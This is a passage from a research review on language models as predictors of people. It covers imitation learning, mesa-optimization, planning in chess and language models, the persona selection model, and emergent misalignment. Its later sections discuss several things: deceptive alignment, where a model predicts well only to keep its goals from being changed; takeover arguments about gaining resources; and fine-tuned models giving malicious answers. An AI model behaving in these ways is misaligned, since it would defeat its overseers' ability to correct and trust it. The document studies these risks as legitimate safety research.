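In later work with Shiran Yue, Oh and Schuler attribute the reversal to rare words, which larger models predict much better than people do. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues suggested in 2022 that models retain too much context, since limiting it made them fit reading times better. Both explanations could be true, because a reader may lack the model's knowledge as well as its memory.

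In 2025 Kuribayashi and colleagues also challenged the usual interpretation of the reversal. They calculated word probabilities from the middle layers of large models, before processing was complete, and found that these fitted people as well as or better than those from small models. So a large model's final probabilities can differ from a reader's expectations even when some of its earlier ones are close. Binz and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models predicted reading times better than versions post-trained to follow instructions. Across their own larger collection of experiments, newer base models predicted people better than older models did, so the reversal in reading times isn't a general rule about human behaviour.

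### Brain recordings

The reading-time result seems to conflict with Schrimpf's earlier finding that models that predict text better also match brain activity better. Oh and Gobet cite a 2025 study that supports Schrimpf's finding. In it, Gao and colleagues (not the group that studied web addresses) found that larger base models matched brain responses better, with no sign of a reversal.

Both findings can be true because the two comparisons use different parts of the model. A reading-time study uses only one number per word, the surprisal, and can't remove the effect of the model's unusual knowledge of names from it. A larger model can contain the features that a reader's brain uses along with many that it doesn't, and a brain study can pick out the useful ones by fitting a regression to thousands of activations.

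Centaur's match with brain data has the same limitation. Binz and colleagues used recordings of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the spaceship-style game. For each participant and brain region, they fitted a regression to predict brain activity from Centaur's activations before each choice and after the feedback. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's at every layer they compared, and much better than the variables in a cognitive model. But any activations that record a win can predict activity in a brain region that responds to wins. So the result shows that the brain and the network share information, but not that they reach a choice by the same steps.

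In a second comparison, five people read 1,000 six-word sentences. Centaur's match with their brain activity was only a tiny bit better than Llama's, with a difference in correlation of 0.007 and a confidence interval that almost included zero. Binz and colleagues mainly wanted to check that the extra training hadn't reduced this match.

### Predicting a group and predicting a person

A model can be right about a population but wrong about most of its members. Suppose 70 of 100 people would answer yes to a survey question, and a researcher uses three methods to predict each person's answer.

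| Method | Predicted share of yes answers | Individuals predicted correctly | Correlation with the real answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict yes for everybody | 100% | 70% | Undefined |
| Predict yes for 70 people chosen at random | 70% | 58% on average | 0 on average |
| Identify 60 of the 70 who say yes and 20 of the 30 who say no | 70% | 80% | 0.52 |

The second method matches the population's distribution of choices exactly without using any information about individuals. The first predicts more individuals' choices correctly, but it can't tell any two people apart. To show that a model has captured something about a particular person, researchers have to compare its accuracy with what it could achieve by guessing from the group.

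In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to predict how 1,052 individual Americans would answer survey questions. Each person gave a two-hour interview about their life, and a language model given the transcript then answered as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, these agents matched about 69 per cent of people's answers. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers, so the agents did 85 per cent as well as the people themselves. Agents given only demographic facts did about 71 per cent as well, so the interviews helped, but most of the agents' accuracy was possible without them.

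Later tests with new questions have been less encouraging. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of members of an American survey panel, using each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 19 studies with 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's. The personal data made the twins better at telling people apart, but did little to improve predictions of anyone's exact answer. Some of the difference from Park's results may be because his survey measured fairly stable attitudes that a long interview may well touch on, while these studies covered a wider range of responses.

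In 2026, Binz and colleagues published a much larger test, using 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Before each person's record, they added facts such as age, gender, nationality and education, laid out as an interview. The effect on prediction ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, depending on the model. Even in experiments on how behaviour changes with age, the extra facts gave no clear benefit. As with the diarists, such facts add little once a predictor has data on many of a person's choices. Even without that data, nationality is a weak predictor of how someone plays a slot machine.

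Digital twins are also at a disadvantage because researchers usually build them from post-trained assistants. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted people worse than their base versions in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The reason may be that training for correct answers undoes what the model learned about human errors in pretraining.

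A person's behaviour in other tasks may predict their choices better than their demographic details do. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected 261,551 decisions for *Cross-Centaur* from 591 people, each assigned six of twelve tasks. They trained a model to predict a person's decisions in one task from the same person's decisions in another. The table gives the model's loss on people outside the training data when the two tasks were of different kinds.

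| Task predicted | Qwen3-14B base model | Centaur | Cross-Centaur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slot-machine games | 0.883 | 0.828 | 0.787 |
| Choices about risk and delay | 0.735 | 0.802 | 0.720 |
| Categories and estimates | 0.819 | 0.875 | 0.809 |
| Sharing and cooperation | 1.181 | 1.204 | 1.160 |

Outside the slot-machine games, Cross-Centaur beat an ordinary base model by only 0.01 to 0.02 nats, and Centaur did worse than the base model. All three models received the person's behaviour in the first task, so these differences measure the effect of the training, not the benefit of knowing the person's earlier behaviour. Asano and colleagues tested that benefit by altering the prompts, and report that Cross-Centaur's gains depended on being given the right person's earlier behaviour. How someone acted in one experiment therefore helped to predict what they did in another, whereas knowing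 their age and nationality had not helped in Binz's tests.

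## Predicting people who plan, and whether that creates an agent inside the predictor

Many people write with a plan. A novelist might hide a key under a doormat in chapter two because a character will need it in chapter nine. A predictor that could work out these plans would have a lower loss on the words that depend on them. The fourth step of the argument about writers' minds is that a predictor that simulates planners ends up with agent-like structure of its own.

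David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that a flexible learner biased towards simple explanations, if trained to imitate human decisions, should end up with a good approximation of the process that produces them, which involves planning. The approximation probably won't be exact, so the learner might contain a planner whose aims differ from the person's. Such a planner could be dangerous, because gaining resources and avoiding interference help with almost any aim.

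In Krueger's example, the person plans only a limited time ahead, but the learner comes to plan without that limit. He was quite unsure how much the problem matters. Small errors in the imitation may be harmless, and developers could choose models that can't easily represent a planner. The person may also rely on information that the learner lacks, in which case the learner's solution could look very different.

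### Why a learner might become a planner

Suppose taxi drivers in a town with 100 junctions and 200 streets record every turn they take, and a model learns to predict the next turn from the driver's position and destination. The model could store a table with one entry for each pair of position and destination, or 9,900 entries. Each junction has four exits on average, so each entry takes about 2 bits and the whole table takes about 19,800 bits.

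The model could instead store a map and a program that finds routes. Naming the two ends of a street takes about 13 bits and its travel time perhaps 5 more, so the map takes about 3,700 bits. This planner is shorter than the table if the program fits into 2 kilobytes, and a simple route-finding program needs only a few hundred bytes. The planner is also easier to update when a street closes, because only one street has to be deleted from the map, while hundreds of entries in the table may need to change.

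In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimization for cases like this. Training is a form of optimization because it searches for parameters that score well. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. That objective may differ from the training objective. Krueger later added a note that his post can be read as arguing that imitating human decisions is especially likely to produce mesa-optimization.

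The taxi example may overstate the planner's advantage. Most trips from the north of a town to the south cross the same bridge, so a few rules can replace thousands of entries in the table. Training also doesn't directly minimize program length. A route search takes many steps in sequence, and a network has a fixed number of layers, so a method that is short to write down can still be hard for a network to run.

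### Three things that an agent inside could mean

People who say that a predictor contains an agent, or agent-like structure, may have any of these in mind:

- A represented agent is a record of what somebody wants and believes, which the predictor uses to predict that person's choices.
- A planning routine compares options by their results, and the predictor runs it to find out what somebody will choose.
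- A steering goal is a result that the whole system's outputs serve, whatever the context and whoever the system is predicting.

The taxi example shows how a system can have the first two without a steering goal. A trip to the station takes 10 minutes over the bridge, 12 by Market Street and 14 by the ring road. This morning the bridge is closed. The predictor has a record of what each driver wants and knows, and it runs the same routine on each record.

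| Driver | Wants | Knows about the closure | Predicted turn | Quickest open route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | A quick trip | No | Bridge | Market Street |
| Ben | A quick trip | Yes | Market Street | Market Street |
| Carla | A long trip, because she charges by the minute | Yes | Ring road | Market Street |

For Anna, the routine uses her out-of-date map, and for Carla it looks for the longest trip. The predictor takes each goal from the driver's record and stops using it when it moves on to the next driver. A system whose own goal was quick trips would write "Market Street" every time and be wrong about Anna and Carla. If it gave Carla's actual turn a probability of 1/8, it would lose 3 bits on that turn, while a predictor that gave it 7/8 would lose 0.19 bits. Training on the drivers' records would therefore work against a fixed preference for quick trips.

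If every driver in the data were like Ben, though, a network with the goal of a quick trip built in would predict just as well as one that read the goal from a record, and we couldn't tell the two apart by their outputs in training. A built-in goal would make predictions of human text worse because millions of people wrote that text and they wanted different things.

### The case that imitation is probably safe

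Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of people probably wouldn't take total control over humanity and then let everyone die. They reason that nobody has ever gained such control, and very few people who did would let everyone die, so a system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person. They also answer six opposing arguments, including Krueger's, which they restate with four premises.

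| Premise, as Cohen and Hutter restate it | Their answer |
| --- | --- |
| "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would" | They don't dispute it |
| Some recorded human actions will fit the simpler idea | Even very careful people don't take over the world to make sure of finishing a task, so their actions are easy to tell from optimal ones |
| In similar situations, the imitator will then pursue X in the best possible way | A model in which people act like people everywhere is simpler than one with exceptions for a few special contexts |
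| The best possible way usually involves gaining control over humanity | They don't dispute it |

Evidence can quickly overcome a preference for simplicity. Suppose an unlimited planner takes 20 fewer bits to describe than a human-like planner, so a learner initially treats it as about a million times more probable. The human-like planner gives each decision people actually make a probability of 1/2, and the unlimited planner gives it 1/8. Each decision therefore removes 2 bits of the unlimited planner's advantage. After 10 decisions the two are equally probable, and after 30 the odds against the unlimited planner are about a trillion to one.

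However, the argument in Krueger's own post requires only a slightly wrong planner, not an optimal one. Cohen and Hutter also consider a version of this, in which the learner settles on an explanation close to the right one. They reply that if a better explanation is only a small change away, training will probably make the change. This is convincing where the data distinguish the two explanations. But a gardener who plans one season ahead and one who plans without limit both sow beans in spring, so training on records of sowing beans wouldn't favour either explanation. The gardeners would differ only in long-run choices, such as whether to plant walnut trees. Human writing describes many long-run choices, but very few made by anyone with the power to take over the world.

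Krueger replied that the point about evidence was a very good argument. His concern was always that the learned planning would exceed human planning, because planning without human limits is probably simpler. An ideal learner might rule out such unlimited planning immediately, but he pictures a neural network learning through a series of sudden insights. It might discover planning in general before it learned the limits and shortcuts of human planning, and it could be dangerous in between. This matters less for a model that only predicts existing text, since nobody acts on its predictions halfway through training. It would still matter if the later corrections covered only the situations in the data.

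### A plan that nobody carries out

Cohen and Hutter also discuss Yudkowsky's argument, in a 2023 post, that a system able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must itself contain that ability. They accept that a routine for this reasoning may exist, but point out that it needs to be given a goal, a list of available actions and an account of their effects. Given the goal of manufacturing computers, it might return a plan to send certain emails and make certain payments. The plan is then a set of values in a computer's memory, and no computers get made unless something carries it out.

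A model that predicts people who plan may contain a planning routine, but I find no step in the argument from imitation that shows the model also has a goal steering its own behaviour.

People can turn a predicted plan into action by connecting a model's output to an email account. The plan carried out is then the predicted person's, so whether it is harmless depends on whom the model is predicting.

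A predictor could also have a goal related to prediction itself. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that very good prediction might require decisions about what to think about, and that the part making those decisions would aim at accuracy. Accuracy would be a steering goal, because it stays the same whoever the model is predicting. Cohen and Hutter answer that it is a very short-term one. Such a part needs to model only how its choices affect the calculation in progress, and modelling their effects on the outside world would add complexity without improving prediction.

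The hardest case to test is an agent that predicts well during training only so that training won't change its own goals. Hubinger and colleagues called this deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that imitation would produce it.

One argument is that the agent would need to believe that it is running on a computer on Earth and that its outputs affect its parameters, and nothing in the task of imitation leads to those beliefs. This argument is less convincing for language models, because their training text includes descriptions of how developers train language models, though a model could learn all of that and still have no reason to apply it to its own outputs.

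Cohen and Hutter's other reason depends less on what the agent believes. To predict well, the network must also contain a part that works out what people would do. During training, the agent's only useful job is to approve that part's answer every time, which takes no intelligence. Training should therefore gradually replace the agent with something simpler, or reuse its parameters to improve the predictions. They say this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how developers design the network.

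### Chess networks that learned from planners

Chess can directly test what a network learns from a planner's outputs. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million Lichess games. The network learned to predict the chess program Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move, using about 15 billion examples. To play, a short program ran the network on every legal move and chose the one with the highest estimate. This system reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, and about 2300 against other chess programs.

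Stockfish gets its estimates by examining a great many possible continuations, while the network produces each of its own in a single pass. So training can compress much of a planner's work into a fixed amount of computation. The network isn't simply recalling positions, because most positions after the opening are new. (The parts of an agent are also oddly divided here. The network supplies the expected results, and the short program outside it does the choosing.)

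In this experiment, playing without search means that no program around the network tries out sequences of moves. The network might still look ahead within its layers. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence of this in a different network, from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Leela combines the network with a search, and the network is trained to predict the moves that the search ends up favouring, so it imitates a planner.

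Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that had a clear best line of play for several moves and that the network solved but a weaker one didn't. They then replaced the activations at individual squares with activations from a slightly altered position. The replacement had an unusually large effect at the square where the player's second move should land, sharply reducing the probability of the correct first move, even though no piece would reach that square until after the opponent's reply. A probe also predicted the second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

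This supports Krueger's first premise, since a network that learned from a planner's choices acquired some of the planning. But the researchers chose positions in which looking ahead should matter, and their evidence is only for looking a few moves ahead along one line of play, which is much less than searching and comparing many lines.

We also can't learn from Leela's network whether planning brings a steering goal with it, because every game in its training had the same goal. Like a model trained only on drivers such as Ben, it doesn't have to keep the goal separate. By contrast, Maia-2 and Karvonen's model learned from people of varying strength. Maia-2 detects a threat and still predicts that a beginner will overlook it, and Karvonen's model plays worse when researchers lower its estimate of the players' skill. If either network had winning as a steering goal, it would be hard to explain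 why it plays so badly when predicting a beginner's moves.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line about hunger "like a starving rabbit". Its activations already represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the second line with "a powerful habit" instead.

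*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses this couplet to distinguish planning from improvisation. An improviser writes one word at a time and looks for a rhyme near the end of the line, while a planner picks the rhyme early and writes towards it. Claude changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which suggests planning.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a post-trained model, so this doesn't show that prediction alone produces planning. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, nearly all of them in both a base and a post-trained version. For example, they averaged each model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". Adding the difference at a single token moved the next line towards the new rhyme. After a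 first line ending in "brick", one model's second line changed from "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain".

To find out whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Even without the first line, every model chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

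Other experiments suggest something more limited. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it represents a future word, and that representation causes it both to produce the word and to prepare the text for it. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that expects "accountant" should first write "an". The smallest models always wrote "a". The largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Removing the features for the expected noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many of the mistakes.

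The base versions did slightly better on this task than the post-trained ones, so the ability comes from pretraining. But it's debatable whether to call it planning. A writer chooses "an" because "accountant" is already in mind. A model that represents "accountant" at that point may be inferring the writer's intention, as a good predictor of the writer should. In pretraining, expecting a word is the same as planning to write it, and when the model generates its own text, the same representation works as a plan.

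The Qwen-3 models mostly improvised their couplets. They wrote much of the second line with little sign of planning, then retrieved the rhyme from the first line near the end. Hanna and Ameisen could switch the largest models to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The words before it also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words had.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) helps explain the disagreement. Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families, of up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, where a plan for the second line might form. Replacing those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme switched the rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but hardly ever in the other models, which still relied on the last word of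 the first line.

Maar and colleagues also usually intervened at that last word. Changing its representation is a little like changing the word itself, so a model that improvises would also follow the new rhyme. When they intervened at the line break instead, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. It also appeared in the base versions of both, so prediction alone can produce a plan for a line of verse, although most of these models seem to write verse without one.

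The plans are also short. A goal of ending the line with "rabbit" disappears when the line is finished, so it isn't a steering goal. Nor do the plans carry over between tasks. In Gemma2 9B, different components handle rhymes and answers to questions. Hanna and Ameisen expect models to learn planning piecemeal, starting with the common cases that reduce the loss most, rather than as one general mechanism. That doesn't fit well with Krueger's picture of a network that suddenly discovers planning and only later learns its limits, though larger models might learn differently.

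### Where stored patterns should run out

A sceptic can explain most of these results without any planning. Ruoss's network shows how far training can compress a planner's outputs, and a rule such as "if the trip is long and the driver is going south, expect the bridge" needs no search. To tell a planner from a collection of such rules, a researcher needs a situation that the training data don't cover and that changes which option is best. On the first morning the bridge is closed, the rule still predicts that Ben will take the bridge, while a planner removes the bridge from the map and predicts Market Street.

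Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues ran a test of this kind with puzzles about stacking blocks. In 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third of them. It solved fewer than 5 per cent when the researchers replaced the names of the moves with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast" but kept the structure of the puzzles the same. A program that searches for plans would do equally well on both versions. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, solved 98 per cent of the ordinary puzzles and 53 per cent of the renamed ones. These drops show that much of both models' success depended on familiar wording. They don't prove that either model lacked a planning routine, because misleading names might distract a person too.

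A network's depth also limits how far it can plan. Even if it explores every street at once, it needs another round of computation for each further street on the route, so a network with 80 layers can't trace a route of 200 streets in one pass by this method. Long written reasoning, such as o1-preview's, eases this limit.

But a predictor of people needs to search only as far as they do. A driver who finds the bridge closed probably follows the diversion signs, and predicting that takes no search. Doing its own search would help the predictor most when the writer has spent a long time on an unusual problem and records only the answer, such as an engineer writing down the final design of a bridge. Such passages are a small part of most text, so they contribute little to the average loss. Pretraining therefore gives only a weak incentive to learn deep, general planning, even though it would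 help a model predict those passages.

### Imitating people and pursuing results

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that imitation and the pursuit of results lead to very different systems. In his 2025 post series *Foom & Doom*, he pointed out that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. A model that has learned what people write after a certain sentence will write the same thing when it generates text. Human learning is different. A child who can predict when a teacher will shout doesn't start shouting at those moments, because the child's behaviour depends on what the child wants.

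On this view, a language model can behave like someone with goals because people with goals wrote its training text, and the behaviour doesn't have to serve a separate goal of the model's own. Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, is mainly about future systems. He says the extra danger he and other pessimists expect comes from much more capable systems, which he thinks would differ systematically from today's language models even if they grew out of research on them.

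Byrnes's reason is that he doubts imitation can capture how people learn over a long time. A model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, because the training text contains people at both stages. He argues that it wouldn't learn the process that took Joe from the first stage to the second well enough to invent a field nobody has written about. To do that for long without human help, a system would need a way to tell good ideas from bad ones, and he thinks this would amount to an objective. As the system kept learning, the objective would influence it more and the imitation of people would influence it less.

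One reader objected that people do invent new fields, so a model that can't is a poor imitator. The objection is fair for perfect imitation, but pretraining scores each token separately, and a model could predict the text of Joe's notes very well without learning as he does. If Byrnes is right, Krueger's first premise fails for some of the most important human planning, because a model wouldn't learn it by imitation. The danger Krueger described would then be more likely to come from training that rewards results, including some forms of post-training.

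Hanna and Ameisen give a more concrete reason to expect a difference. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives the writer's "an" as its next input, so the mistake doesn't affect the text that follows. A model that trains on its own outputs has to continue from whatever it wrote, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer. Hanna and Ameisen suggest this may put more pressure on the model to plan.

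## AI assistants as predicted characters

An AI assistant begins as a predictor of text. A developer can give a base model a transcript in which someone asks an assistant for help, end it where the reply should begin, and let the model continue. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made a helpful reply a likely continuation without changing the network. The model predicted what a character called the Assistant would say, much as it might predict David's text to a guest about the wine.

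The model may still be predicting a character after post-training, though a more helpful one. If so, what it learned about writers in pretraining explains much of how assistants behave. But post-training may also build something that doesn't depend on any character in the training text.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that AI assistants are still largely predicted characters. They claim that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training refines one of these, the Assistant. On this view, we can predict what the system will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

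On their account, a base model has a probability distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude and some manipulative. Each training example is evidence about which one is speaking, so it raises the probability of characters who would have given that reply and lowers the probability of the others. After training, the model still has a distribution over characters, which the conversation can shift further. They don't claim that the Assistant explains everything the system does, or that post-training teaches no new skills.

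They also say the idea isn't new, and credit Andreas and janus, among others. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that people should describe chatbots as playing roles. In 2025, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *the void* that the assistant character was poorly defined at first and took shape as people used it.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring them can make the text easier to predict. This is author inference, which needn't involve simulating the speaker's thoughts, though a model may also represent their mental states. On this view, the Assistant is a patchwork of many speakers and may have values that its developers never intended.

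Marks and colleagues begin with odd behaviour that developers had no reason to train. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a blazer and tie. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, it named making paperclips as the goal, a stock example from stories about AI takeover.

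These cases show that human writing shapes an assistant's replies, but they are weak evidence for a persona. Nearly all explanations of sugar cravings were written by humans who used the phrase "our ancestors", so a model relying only on word statistics would produce it too.

Assistants also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the model's limited ability to portray the Assistant, as when a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water gives a character the wrong figure. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because humanlike behaviour supports it and strange behaviour can be attributed to poor portrayal. The theory therefore needs to predict something surprising.

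### Bad code as evidence about the speaker

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after being trained on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This is known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of malicious answers as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a rate of about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1.

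The persona selection model explains this as an inference about who would write such code. Suppose an assistant has a 90 per cent chance of being well-meaning, a 9 per cent chance of being careless and a 1 per cent chance of being malicious. On an ordinary request, a well-meaning assistant leaves a serious security hole 1 per cent of the time, a careless one 20 per cent of the time and a malicious one 80 per cent of the time.

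| Insecure programs seen | Well-meaning | Careless | Malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 26% | 51% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 12% | 88% |
| 3, each requested for a security course | 90% | 9% | 1% |

A malicious assistant would also give harmful answers on other subjects, so the change should spread beyond code. In the last row, all three kinds of assistant would supply the code, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Betley and colleagues found a similar pattern. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

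The match is only approximate. A reader who updated like this would be certain of malice long before the 6,000th example, yet GPT-4o answered most questions normally. Someone who secretly sabotages code might well be pleasant in conversation, which could explain the normal answers but not the open praise for dictators among the bad ones. If the model is inferring a character, the character seems closer to a villain in a story than to a real saboteur.

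Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, varied the context more widely. They put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example and removed it for testing. This almost eliminated the broad misalignment, while the model still learned to write insecure code. A more specific instruction, that the assistant's code often contained subtle errors, also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors did not.

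They also produced misalignment by training a model on harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes didn't have this effect. Copying bad behaviour into new settings can't explain the result, because the answers contained no bad behaviour to copy. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives malice in these answers anyway. It might also be enough for the model to infer that the speaker isn't the usual agreeable assistant.

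### Features for villains

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, compared the features' activity before and after GPT-4o learned to give bad advice, and selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. Then they added each of these to the original model's activations to see which caused misaligned answers.

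The strongest feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. Its activity rose more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one. Several of the other features with strong effects were related to sarcasm.

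They propose that training strengthens these features because a villain or a joker is more likely to give the bad advice, so the features lower the loss. Each feature is also linked to many other behaviours, which is why the change spreads.

Models trained on subtly wrong advice became slightly more misaligned than models trained on absurd advice, such as never seeing a doctor. The models trained on absurd advice gave more satirical answers, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. This fits the idea of assistants as predicted characters quite well, because absurd advice is what you would expect from somebody joking, while subtle errors suggest bad intent. However, the scoring treated satire as incoherent rather than misaligned, which may account for some of the difference in misalignment.

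Wang and colleagues also rewarded o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, for incorrect answers. The model received only a score, with no examples of a bad character's writing to copy, but it too became broadly misaligned. It sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning. They easily reversed the misalignment in GPT-4o, where about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent.

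In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues reported similar results for persona vectors, which are directions that represent traits such as evil and sycophancy. The same direction was involved whether a prompt or further training brought out the trait. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that training acts like added context.

If these features come from training on text about villains, training on more of it might cause misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Adding a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated such features and found many stories of villains and domination. Training on those documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned, but training on artificial questions and answers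 with the same content did.

This makes sense if the model tracks who is speaking, because a novel about a tyrant is then evidence about the tyrant, while an answer in a dialogue is evidence about the Assistant. But stories can also affect the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained only on third-person stories about human characters. When the helpful, friendly characters had a peculiar habit, such as talking about crows in certain situations, the Assistant acquired it. A villain may be too unlike the Assistant for his habits to transfer.

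### The Assistant among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped where the Assistant lies in relation to other characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, that direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the default Assistant was near the consultants' end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default Assistant's average activations and those of the other roles.

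Steering a model away from the Assistant made it more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen 3 32B was prompted to act as an economist and state where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that developed it. After steering, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace.

Lu and colleagues tested what the axis meant before post-training by adding it to the activations of base models as they continued the phrase "My job is to". The continuations then described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. So post-training seems to have built the Assistant partly from helpful human professionals and later added that it is an AI. This is some of the best evidence for the persona selection model, although it doesn't come from a separate group, since Lindsey is an author of both papers.

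Other work also finds that representations of traits and emotions come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that directions for traits form early in pretraining and survive post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion as accurately in base models as in post-trained ones, and that post-training only rearranges how the models represent it. The paper presents this as support for the persona selection model. But any model that predicts novels has to recognize a frightened character, so probes alone don't show that the Assistant's own expressions of distress depend on the same representations.

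Interventions come closer to showing this for other traits. In a 2024 study cited by Marks and colleagues, Adly Templeton and colleagues found features for sarcasm and secrecy that were active when people in pretraining text showed those traits. Adding the features to a model's activations made the Assistant sarcastic or secretive.

The Assistant character also varies with the conversation. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to their usual position when discussing code, but drifted away when a simulated user described emotional problems or pressed them about their nature. The user's latest message predicted the model's position in its next reply much better than it predicted how far that position had moved since the previous reply. A predictor would behave this way if it were estimating what kind of character would give the next reply.

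Drift made harmful answers more common, but the role also mattered. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues stopped the activations from falling below a set level on the axis, harmful responses to prompts designed to bring out a bad persona fell by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

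### Explanations without a character

Emergent misalignment might not involve inferring anything about a speaker. Nadaf describes an alternative in which training strengthens whatever directions help with the narrow task. If the direction that makes medical advice reckless also affects financial advice, strengthening it will change both.

Nadaf looked for such directions by giving Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The difference in activations therefore reflected only the description of the speaker. The differences for four unrelated topics overlapped far more than expected by chance. Removing these directions throughout training on bad advice lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment rates of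 up to 45.4 per cent.

The removal result is weaker than it looks, because the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. It may have blocked the training's entire effect, rather than just the behaviour's spread to other subjects. Nadaf also used a post-trained model, so the experiment can't show where the directions came from.

The evidence about context was mixed too. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7 per cent more strongly than a step on the same code labelled as educational, but a step on ordinary chat pushed it more strongly than either. After training, models given insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those given educational code 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. So labelling the code as educational didn't reduce misaligned answers in this model, although that effect is central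 to the explanation by inference.

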